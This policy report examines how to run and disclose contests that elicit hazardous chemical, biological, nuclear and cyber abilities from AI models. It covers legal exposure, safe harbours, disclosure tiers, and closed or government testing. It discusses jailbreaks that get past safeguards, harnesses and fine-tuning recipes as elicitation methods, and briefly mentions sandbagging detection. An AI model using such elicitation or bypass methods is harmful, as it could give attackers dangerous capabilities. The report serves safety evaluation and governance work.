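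The government has enforced the principle against people with no access to secrets. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by a writer who had relied on unclassified sources. It dropped the case after others published similar information, so higher courts never ruled on whether the restriction was constitutional. A private organiser also could not score nuclear answers properly, because anyone able to check them would probably be bound by secrecy. This helps explain why Anthropic tested its models for nuclear risk with a US government agency.

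### A British contrast

Under section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, a person can commit a crime just by collecting, recording or possessing information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist. Since 2019, the offence has also covered viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew what kind of information it was, but they need not prove any terrorist purpose, which is the main difference from section 842(p) in the United States. A defendant can offer a reasonable excuse, which prosecutors then have to disprove. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a prisoner who said he had collected such material to annoy the prison staff had no reasonable excuse, even if his account was true.

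The Act now names academic research and journalism as purposes that can provide an excuse. A university virologist would therefore have a good defence, but a hobbyist competing for $25,000 would have a less certain one. Prosecutions also need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, so a case against an honest tester is unlikely. An entrant who saved a model's accurate weapons instructions would still be relying on the defence and on the prosecutor's judgement.

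### One contest in two countries

A charity in Boston might run a biology contest, and an engineer in Manchester might enter it using a helpful-only model that an American company hosts in Virginia.

| Step | Organiser in Boston | Entrant in Manchester | Developer in Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organiser sends the questions | Export controls, if they contain controlled technology | Section 58, if they would help a terrorist | None |
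| The entrant questions the model | Export controls, if it counts as the exporter | Terms of service, and section 58 for viewing or saving answers | Export controls, if it counts as the exporter |
| The entrant's agent breaks into an outside computer | Negligence claims | Negligence claims, and hacking law if the break-in was intended | Negligence claims |
| The entrant submits an answer, and a foreign judge reads it | The deemed export rule | British export controls | None |
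| The organiser sends the winning method to other entrants | Export controls, and section 842(p) if it knows that one of them plans violence | Section 58, for anyone in Britain who receives it | None |

A file that is lawful to send can therefore still put its recipient at legal risk. The charity might correctly conclude that its questions contain no controlled technology and that it has no violent purpose, but the entrant might need a reasonable excuse for opening them. A lawyer who checked only American law would miss the risk to the entrant.

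The organiser could reduce the risk by keeping the questions and answers on its own system and letting the entrant submit only a harness. The entrant would then have no hazardous file and might never see a hazardous answer. The organiser would still need to check which of its judges were foreign nationals.

### Terms of service and suspended accounts

Most entrants are far more likely to face action from an AI company than criminal prosecution. AI companies' terms of service are contracts that generally forbid attempts to bypass safeguards or obtain dangerous content. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading developers' terms let them sue researchers or close their accounts without giving a reason.

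Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, accounted for the most. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its model copied protected images. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and had difficulty opening new accounts because the company blocked credit cards and email addresses. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined. They withheld most details of the suspensions to protect researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot judge how many were mistakes.

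Account suspension matters more in a contest than in ordinary research, because an entrant who wins an appeal after the deadline can no longer compete. The threat also changes what people test. Longpre et al. reported, from informal discussions with colleagues, that researchers sometimes chose milder attacks because they feared the consequences. They thought Meta's Llama models were popular partly because researchers could download them and so had no account to lose.

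A lawsuit is less likely but possible. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Companies might also use the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Doing so wilfully for private financial gain can be a crime, and a cash prize could count as such a gain. It is doubtful, though, that a safeguard against weapons questions is a lock of this kind. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI research, partly because it thought researchers' problems came more from companies' control of their platforms than from this law.

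### Promises not to sue or suspend

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. In a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws, and would treat their work as authorised under the hacking statute. In a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend these researchers, and would offer a transparent appeal if it did suspend them. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers on the company's behalf and take responsibility for any misuse through their accounts. Above all, the company would no longer be the only judge of whether someone had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic each had that sole authority under their policies at the time.

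OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour for security research to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained unclear. In 2025 *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and others, proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems, legal protection for the people who file them, and a way to pass the reports on to every affected developer. Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties give accepted entrants a narrower permission that covers only the agreed test.

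Such promises would remove the most common risk in a CBRN contest but not the most serious ones, because a company can waive its own right to sue but not export controls, the Atomic Energy Act or section 58. Longpre and colleagues say their legal safe harbour covers only civil liability and would not protect research that is already illegal. They recommended that governments issue guidance and, where appropriate, protection from prosecution. A safe harbour also would not give anyone access to a helpful-only model, and its rules would not cover an agent that strayed into outside systems. Passing reports between developers works well for ordinary flaws, but a report containing a correct answer about a pathogen could count as an export each time it crossed a border.

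The technical safe harbour would be hardest to apply to CBRN questions, because a company cannot tell an honest tester from a dangerous one by reading their prompts. The company would have to vet testers in advance, which would delay contestants and exclude some of them.

### Britain's authorised testers

UK law had already blocked tests of whether AI models would produce child sexual abuse images. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet confirms that creating or possessing such images is illegal even if an AI system made them. A developer whose test produced one could therefore commit a crime. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) said that companies could not check whether their safeguards worked because they were "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk". Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the same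 concern in the House of Lords, that testers could be prosecuted for images they created during a test.

Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed ministers to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. No one can be authorised until Parliament approves the regulations. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Ministers may attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation, and the regulations may make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

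The defence would not cover a CBRN contest, because it applies to a list of offences involving obscene material, intimate images and child abuse, and section 58 is not on it. Ministers can change the list by regulation, but the government justified that power as a way to keep the list up to date with the law on prohibited images. Using the power to add terrorism or weapons offences would probably invite a legal challenge, so an organiser should assume that CBRN testing would need a new Act.

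The comparison with child-abuse imagery also has limits. The law on that imagery banned the output itself, with few exceptions, so developers could hardly test at all. Most of the weapons laws depend on purpose or knowledge, which is why AI companies can already test their models for biological risk without a special defence. A similar scheme would help most where the information itself is restricted, as under section 58 and the Atomic Energy Act. It would suit a small group of known testers better than an open contest, because the government would have to decide in advance whom to authorise.

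## Can the winning methods be published?

A legal contest can still produce a winning method that the organiser should not publish. In biology and chemistry, a better way of drawing out a model's hazardous abilities is as useful to an attacker as to an evaluator. Organisers can usually publish the score and an outline of how the winner got it, but they can seldom justify publishing the method before someone has built a defence against what it makes possible. Withholding the method makes the score much harder to believe.

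### Why a winning entry is an information hazard

Shevlane and colleagues name four products of a dangerous-capability test that could help the capability spread, all of which a contest could produce: the results, the test dataset, the elicitation techniques and any models the testers trained.

An elicitation technique is hazardous because a bad actor may be able to use it on a similar model. Shevlane and colleagues urge particular caution over techniques that took creativity, expertise or long experimentation to develop. Organisers offer prizes for these techniques, so a more successful contest is likely to produce a more dangerous best entry. An entry that only combined well-known tools, like the agent that solved 95% of the InterCode hacking exercises, would teach attackers little.

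Test datasets are hazardous because other people could train models on them. Publishing a dataset also spoils the test, since later models may learn the answers and score well without having the ability. For trained models, Shevlane and colleagues think it matters whether the testers followed an off-the-shelf method or did original research. They compare the latter to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities.

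Even a score published without the method can do harm as an attention hazard. Shevlane and colleagues repeat an observation about nuclear weapons in the 1940s, that no technical detail was worth as much to a rival as knowing a bomb could be built at all. Similarly, if a public leaderboard shows that someone raised a model's score on a pathogen-related task from 20% to 80%, readers learn that the attempt is worth making and which model to try. They may also learn from the contest's announcement which abilities worry the experts.

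Some attackers read the scientific literature. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, recounts that al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. The programme never led to an attack, so the case is better evidence that publications can give people ideas than that they can enable people to carry them out.

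### Prompts, harnesses and training recipes

Publishing does lasting damage only if nobody can undo it, and this depends on the kind of method.

| Method | Where it works | What anyone can do after publication |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that gets past a safeguard | Mainly on the closed model that the entrant attacked | The developer can block it |
| A harness | On any model able enough to use it | Developers can look for it on their own servers, but not elsewhere |
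| A fine-tuning recipe | On open-weight models, with some adjustment | Nobody can recall it |

A developer that learns of a winning prompt can train its filters to recognise it, then apply the updated filters to all customers. The fix may be incomplete, because a slightly different prompt might still work and other companies' models may have the same weakness. But the developer can keep improving the filters, because the model runs only on its own servers.

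A harness contains little that is specific to one model. CAI's makers and Palisade's staff each got good results by putting a general-purpose model inside a program that could run commands, and anyone can swap in a newer model. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored low in all four harnesses, which suggests that a weak model gains little from one. The same harness could therefore be nearly harmless with today's open-weight models but dangerous with next year's.

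A fine-tuning recipe consists of training examples and instructions for using them. It can be very short, since a single good example is sometimes enough. In a hazardous area of biology, that example would be an information hazard, so publishing the recipe would release both the hazardous example and a method for eliciting the dangerous capability. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) counts powerful fine-tuning datasets and harnesses for AI agents as potential information hazards, along with the weights of dangerously capable models.

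### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

AI companies have already discussed how much of this to disclose. In 2025 their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, set out three levels of disclosure in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

- **Tier 1, public.** This covers the research question, the general methods, the main findings and the study's limitations, along with harmless examples of the tasks.
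- **Tier 2, trusted networks.** Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and key suppliers may see detailed methods, full descriptions of the threat, and what the Forum calls model enhancements, meaning elicitation techniques such as harnesses and fine-tuning.
- **Tier 3, private.** Only those who need the information to protect the model or the public, such as its developer, may see specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets.

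Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted evaluators to publish their elicitation techniques, but too few agreed to put the techniques in Tier 1. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the number of hours evaluators spent and the general principles they used, such as giving the model tools.

Suppose an entrant wins a virology contest by getting a closed model to score 80%. The entry consists of a prompt that stops the model from refusing, a harness, 50 worked examples for fine-tuning, and a transcript of the best run. The Forum does not discuss contests, so deciding which of these parts can be published is partly a matter of judgement.

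| Part of the entry | Tier | What the organiser could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1, unless it points attackers to a weakness | The score, or only an overall level of risk |
| Harness | 2 | Hours of work and general principles |
| Prompt | 3, until a fix or a set date | Nothing until then |
| Training examples | 3, with no release date | Only that the entrant used fine-tuning |
| Transcript | 2 if redacted, otherwise 3 | A short, harmless extract |

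The transcript is the hardest part to judge for publication because it can contain all the other parts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed transcripts may reveal specific pathogens, harnesses or weaknesses in a model's safeguards. It suggests removing sensitive passages that are not central to the result, showing the riskiest material only to evaluators with strong security, and using confidentiality agreements.

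The right tier can also depend on the result. The Forum accepts that researchers who find a dangerous ability may publish little more than an overall level of risk. Even publishing nothing would reveal something about the result. Suppose readers think there is a 30% chance that a contest will uncover a dangerous ability. If the organiser publishes every reassuring result and withholds every alarming one, readers can infer from silence that an entrant succeeded. If the organiser also withholds half of the reassuring results, silence should raise the estimate only to 46% (0.30 ÷ 0.65). It would be simpler to promise in advance to publish the same few facts whatever happens.

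RAND's working paper offers a way to make such decisions early. Researchers rate the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and the two ratings together place the project in one of four risk groups. Researchers may continue a project in a high-risk group but keep its methods or data private, and in rare cases the organisation stops the work. They assess the risk when they propose the project, within eight weeks of starting it and at the end, and an independent group can review their answers. A contest would need the later assessments most, because an organiser cannot rate a method that nobody has invented yet. Entrants would have to agree at the start that the organiser might decide at the end to keep their work secret.

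### What a twelve-month delay would achieve

The Forum suggests that evaluators could share a specific vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time, such as 12 months. This makes sense for a weakness in one closed model, which the developer will probably have fixed or replaced within a year, but much less sense for a harness or a training recipe, for which the Forum sets no such date.

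The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch's index of general ability. If an organiser ran a contest on a new closed model and published the winning method 12 months later, open-weight models of that level would already have been available for about eight months. With a lag of seven months, the upper end of AISI's range for cyber tasks, they would have been available for five. If the closed model had already been on sale for three months when the contest began, these periods would be 11 and eight months. Nobody has measured the lag for hazardous biology, and it could be longer or shorter.

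The delay still does some good, because for those eight months an attacker could have a capable model without the winning method. But from the day of release, the attacker could use the method on that model, with no working safeguards and no company monitoring its use. Releasing the method earlier would not avoid this. If the organiser published it in the third month, readers could save it until suitable open-weight models appeared.

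Waiting makes a method safer to publish only if something else changes in the meantime, such as defenders preparing or ordinary products overtaking the method. Ordinary products can catch up quickly in hacking, as when off-the-shelf Claude Code matched CAI's purpose-built harness in March 2025. An organiser could therefore retest the winning method every few months against the best ordinary product, and publish it once it no longer offered an advantage. This rule would work badly for training examples, because a correct answer to a dangerous question stays correct.

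### The drug-discovery paper

Scientists in chemistry and biology have already had to publish work of this kind. In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, asked a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how others might misuse its drug-design software. The company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and his colleagues had never considered the question. To answer it, they had their program search for toxic molecules instead of medicines. Ekins reproduces the resulting 2022 paper in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* and describes its publication.

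In less than six hours the program proposed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and new molecules that the program predicted would be more toxic than the known ones. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, points out that nobody synthesised any of them. The original paper therefore showed how easily someone could redirect the program, but not that the new molecules were more toxic.

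The researchers did not publish the molecules. They also withheld some details of their approach from the paper but made them available to its reviewers. Spiez Laboratory approved the text before they submitted it, and the editor and reviewers then removed more. Publication took five months, and the journal accidentally released the paper before telling the researchers.

This process kept the details private, but the paper still revealed the idea. The underlying software resembled open-source programs, so a skilled chemist who read the paper would have known roughly what to try. The paper attracted worldwide press coverage, a call from the FBI and invitations from the White House and several international bodies. Ekins says it got more people to think about misuse, but he still asks whether it should have been published at all.

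The harm from publishing a winning method depends on whether the idea is new to the people most likely to misuse it and how much it would help them. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough such agents. That is a fair point about VX, which governments have known how to make for decades. It applies less well to a contest on a capable general-purpose model, where the winning method might help with several stages of a project, not just choosing a molecule.

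An organiser could follow the paper and publish the warning and the score, show the method to a few reviewers, and keep the rest secret. But other evaluators would gain little, because they could not try the method on the next model.

### Microsoft's study of DNA screening

Microsoft's researchers found a better answer to that problem. They had shown that AI protein design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that evaded the software DNA companies use to screen orders. Microsoft reports in the short summary accompanying *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) that thousands of the altered versions went undetected.

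Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers handled the discovery. They began the project in late 2023 and modelled it on coordinated disclosure in computer security. They worked in confidence for 10 months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to test and improve the screening software. They published in *Science* in October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the updates.

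After the fix, the researchers still had to decide what to publish, because the data and methods could still help someone look for new gaps. Microsoft consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything public so that others could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The researchers chose managed access, run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. To get the sensitive material, applicants must state their identity, affiliation and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and those it approves sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms.

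IBBIS holds the material in several levels, from low-risk summaries to complete software. It has rules for declassifying material when the danger subsides and for handing it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft funded an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. IBBIS now controls access to the material from this one study, a role that no agency would take on during the H5N1 dispute.

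A similar scheme could hold winning entries, so that an evaluator with a good reason could borrow last year's best harness to test a new model. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes managed access for biological AI tools in general, so a contest organiser might be able to share the cost of reviewers with others. Reviewers would have to decide quickly, because a harness may be out of date within months.

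But Microsoft had an advantage that most contests would lack. Its researchers had found a gap in a defence, and a known group of companies could close it by updating their software. If an entrant gets a model to plan a difficult virology experiment, there may be nothing to update, especially if the method also works on open-weight models. Organisers could make it more likely that a winning method reveals a fixable gap by choosing tasks that test a particular defence.

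### What the bounties keep secret

The biology bounties are stricter than either precedent. Anthropic bans entrants from disclosing jailbreaks, even those it has already fixed, or anything about the classifiers or the models. The published terms give no end date for this ban. Anthropic itself may store, share or publish whatever entrants submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them. OpenAI applied its agreement in the GPT-5 bounty to "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and used the same words for GPT-5.5.

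Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because the companies reuse their questions and a jailbreak, even after it is fixed, may help attackers find the next one. But the terms are stricter than the Forum's tiers, which would allow wider sharing of a vulnerability after a fix and public reporting of the main findings. An entrant bound by an agreement that covers all findings cannot even announce that a safeguard failed.

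Entrants also give up the bargaining power that people who find ordinary software flaws get from setting a disclosure deadline. Without a deadline, the company can take as long as it likes to fix the flaw, and only the company can tell the public about it. A better agreement might let entrants report an unfixed weakness to a government institute after 90 days, which would put pressure on the company without informing attackers.

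The companies can choose to publish useful research on secret entries. For example, Zhu and colleagues reported how much accuracy models lost under jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty, without revealing the prompts to attackers.

Secrecy may also deter entrants. People often enter contests to build a reputation, and winners who are not allowed to describe their methods gain less of one. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* notes that personal reputation can influence whether someone shares a new way of unlocking an ability. An organiser who wants the method kept secret may therefore need to offer a larger prize, or at least publish the winner's name.

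### What secrecy costs

Nobody can replicate a result without the method. Researchers at Google's Project Zero could overturn Meta's low score for GPT-4 Turbo because they could see how Meta had run the test. If Meta had published only the score, they would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

Small details can change a conclusion about biology too. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as the earlier o1, which suggested that the new model was no better. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares this result with SecureBio's later test on the recommended version, where o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers could understand the difference because OpenAI had stated which version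 it used.

In a secret contest, entrants and the public would also have to trust the judges. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, researchers needed the full records to see that crashes had probably held back the second- and third-placed systems. Without those records, outsiders might have concluded that the winning team had much better ideas. A losing entrant in a secret contest could not check whether it had lost because of a better method, a more stable program or a marking error.

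Withholding the method does the most harm when the organiser claims that a model lacks an ability, because a failure is informative only if the testers tried hard enough. Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that a model has some ability. Good elicitation would reveal the ability, if present, 80% of the time, and poor elicitation 20% of the time. After a failure, the reader should lower the estimate to 17% if the elicitation was good and to 44% if it was poor. A reader who thinks good and poor elicitation equally likely should lower it only to 33%. A description of the method would let readers work out whether 17% or 44% applies.

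Some experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum wanted more disclosure for claims that a model lacks a hazardous ability, because such claims need outside review. They also thought disclosure was less dangerous in these cases, since the evaluator has already checked that the ability is absent. That is true for the tested model, but a harness that fails on one model may succeed on a better one, so organisers should also hesitate to publish failed entries in full.

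### A partial answer

An organiser can show readers much of what they need without publishing the method. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, industry and research. Its 28 criteria cover matters such as how the test relates to a real threat, how the evaluators marked it and how people did on the same questions. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

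For elicitation, a report must at least identify the model version and the active safeguards, and list the prompting methods, tools and harness. To earn full marks, it must give much more detail, including compute limits, a description of any fine-tuning data and, if possible, example prompts. McCaslin and colleagues do not penalise evaluators for leaving out sensitive details if they share them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, that vouches for them in the report. Evaluators can also publish a sample question with the pathogen's name and the key steps redacted.

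A contest organiser could use the same arrangement. For the imagined virology entry, the public would get the score with its margin of error, the model version, the hours of work, the computing budget and a redacted question. A body such as AISI would receive the prompt, harness and training examples, and state whether they produced the score. Its statement would be much more credible if it reran the entry than if it only read the paperwork.

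The standard covers question sets, not laboratory trials or attempts to break safeguards, although McCaslin and colleagues think much of it would apply to those too. It rates only the reporting, so a bad test could get full marks if it is fully described. Readers also have to trust the independent party, which may depend on the developer for access to the model.

Reed and colleagues compared three AI company reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the standard, which came out later that year. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, but none described its elicitation in full, gave an example question or stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have withheld elicitation details to avoid helping attackers or to protect commercially valuable information. Outsiders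 cannot tell which motive applied, but an independent reader with the full details could identify what a company had withheld only for commercial reasons and press it to publish that.

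## What do closed contests and cleared expert panels offer instead?

Organisers who cannot admit everyone or publish the winning methods can still have a model tested in private. They could hold a contest among a few vetted teams, have government specialists do the testing, or rely on independent evaluators. They could also split the work, so that outsiders build harnesses on harmless tasks and a cleared team runs the best ones on hazardous tasks. Government institutes and independent evaluators already test leading models, but closed contests and the split design are still mostly proposals.

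### A contest among vetted teams

In a closed elicitation contest, the organiser might admit five vetted teams and give each access to the same helpful-only model on the developer's servers. The teams would work on the same hazardous tasks without seeing one another's methods. The public would learn the best score and roughly how much work it took, and a government institute could hold the methods.

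No organiser appears to have announced such a contest for a CBRN ability, though a government could have held one in secret. Most of the biology bounties are closed, but their entrants compete to break safeguards and never get a helpful-only model. Nine government bodies, from Singapore, Britain, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere, have jointly tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber security, but they were cooperating to improve their testing methods and treated the models' scores as secondary.

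Using several teams lets the organiser compare what they found and estimate what they all missed. Suppose one team gets the model to solve 12 tasks, another gets it to solve 10, and 8 of these are the same. The first team found 8 of the second team's 10, or 80%. If the teams worked independently, the first team probably found about 80% of everything the model could do, which gives:

estimated number of solvable tasks = 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

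Together the teams solved 14, so about one more probably remains. If they had only 4 in common, the estimated total would be 30, and 12 would remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate is too low if the teams share a blind spot or if some tasks are much easier than others. In AI vs. Humans, every agent that solved 19 of the 20 challenges solved the same 19, so the formula would put the number remaining at zero, but human teams solved the twentieth. An organiser should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum. A single panel cannot produce this estimate.

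### Testing by governments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of this work and was its first public analysis of the trends. AISI has its own tests for chemistry and biology, cyber-attacks and early signs that a model could copy itself, and it has tried out ways to detect sandbagging. Its staff sometimes get models before release or with some safeguards switched off.

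The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. US AISI (2024) described the American cyber tests in a public report. Staff gave the model tools, ran it on a set of capture-the-flag exercises called Cybench and reviewed the transcripts. Cybench is public, so outsiders could later run the same exercises, and the institutes' advantage was access to the model before its release.

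Government institutes publish less about more hazardous subjects. According to AISI's summary of its advice, Canada's AI safety institute favours maximum openness about a test's purpose and method but would withhold CBRN and cyber datasets and insights into jailbreaks. This lets readers see what a test was meant to measure but prevents them from repeating it.

Only a government can legally test a model against secret knowledge, and this restriction matters most for nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top-secret environment.

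After a year of these tests, Anthropic and NNSA began building a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA used what its staff had learned to write a list of warning signs, at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it without exposing government secrets or customers' conversations, Anthropic invented prompts based on NNSA's examples, and NNSA checked the classifier's labels.

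The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying (0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts in general would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none in a set of 80.

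In real use, worrying conversations are much rarer. Suppose 1 in 10,000 is worrying and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 worrying ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. When Anthropic began using the classifier on part of its traffic, it found false alarms, including conversations about news from the Middle East. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running.

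The classifier is a safeguard, so its accuracy does not measure how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons. Anthropic's account gives no results from NNSA's year of testing. But the project shows that a cleared panel can turn secret findings into something a private company can use, and a panel on biology could do the same.

Government testers make ordinary mistakes too. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a staff review of 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own tests. Staff found refusals and faults in tool use, either of which can make a capable model look weak. AISI published the finding to encourage other evaluators to check their own transcripts.

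### Independent evaluators

Private organisations such as SecureBio and METR also test models before release. Some belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, on 4 December 2025. The standard sets minimum conditions for access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and protection of sensitive information.

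SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts money that depends on the results. It discloses any funding in its public reports. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. A developer sees the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable results. If SecureBio removes something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

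SecureBio also goes beyond the standard. It shares some questions with nobody and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest, which can reveal whether the model has already seen the rest. Developers get only summary scores, so they cannot train a model to do better on particular tasks. A contest organiser would need similar rules, because a developer that lent its model could otherwise learn the hazardous questions.

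In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

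Anthropic announced the first such team on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic feared leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. The team does not share its work with METR's other staff, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

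Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may publicly dispute a removal as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

Embedded evaluators mainly check whether a company follows its own safety practices, "at the level of nuts and bolts", as Amodei put it (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Elicitation is only a small part of this, but an evaluator inside the company could see how hard its testers had tried to elicit capabilities, which readers need to know before they trust a low score.

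SecureBio, the evaluator with the most expertise in biology, has the lowest of the three levels of access described in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators at this level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards.

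### Open building, closed testing

In a split design, anyone could enter the first stage. Entrants would build harnesses for harmless tasks, such as diagnosing failed experiments with a safe virus, and submit them as software. The organiser would run every entry on the same model and publish the scores. A cleared team would then connect the best harnesses to a helpful-only model on an isolated network and run the hazardous tasks. The entrants would never see those tasks or the answers, so the organiser would have to vet only that team.

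The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came close to this in late 2024, when it invited proposals for new tests of whether models could act autonomously. It also offered to buy or license harnesses that improved models' performance on planning, coding and similar tasks. Applicants submitted an idea, and AISI's technical staff then chose who should go on to build. The harnesses had to run in Inspect, AISI's testing software, so that staff could use them on other models and tasks. AISI said it wanted the harnesses so that it would not underestimate what the best models could do.

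For the new tests, AISI offered £2,000 for computing to applicants who reached the second stage, and expected to pay £100–200 per hour of development, or £3,000–15,000 for a successful task. It extended the deadline by two weeks, to 14 December, because more people were interested than it had expected. That interest suggests that people will apply to sell such work to a government, but it does not show whether AISI bought a good harness or whether one raised a model's score on a hazardous task.

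At £100–200 an hour, a harness that took 500 hours, as CAI's did, would cost roughly £50,000–100,000. A contest with five vetted teams each doing that much work would cost roughly £250,000–500,000, excluding computing, vetting and secure premises.

### Would a harness carry over to hazardous tasks?

The split design works only if harnesses that do well on harmless tasks also do well on hazardous ones. Suppose 20 harnesses compete and their scores follow a bell curve. On average, the winner will be about 1.9 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores are spread) above the mean. If *r* is the correlation between a harness's scores on harmless and hazardous tasks, then:

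winner's expected lead on hazardous tasks = *r* × 1.9 standard deviations

With a correlation of 0.8, the lead would be about 1.5 standard deviations, and with 0.5 it would be about 0.9. With no correlation, choosing the winner would be no better than picking a harness at random. Taking the best five harnesses instead of only the winner would recover some of the loss.

Experiments on hacking offer some indirect evidence. Claude Code is a tool for ordinary programming, yet it matched the purpose-built CAI in AI vs. Humans and, in the test by Tang and colleagues, beat two research harnesses designed for hacking contests. A good general harness therefore seems to carry over better than one designed for one kind of exercise.

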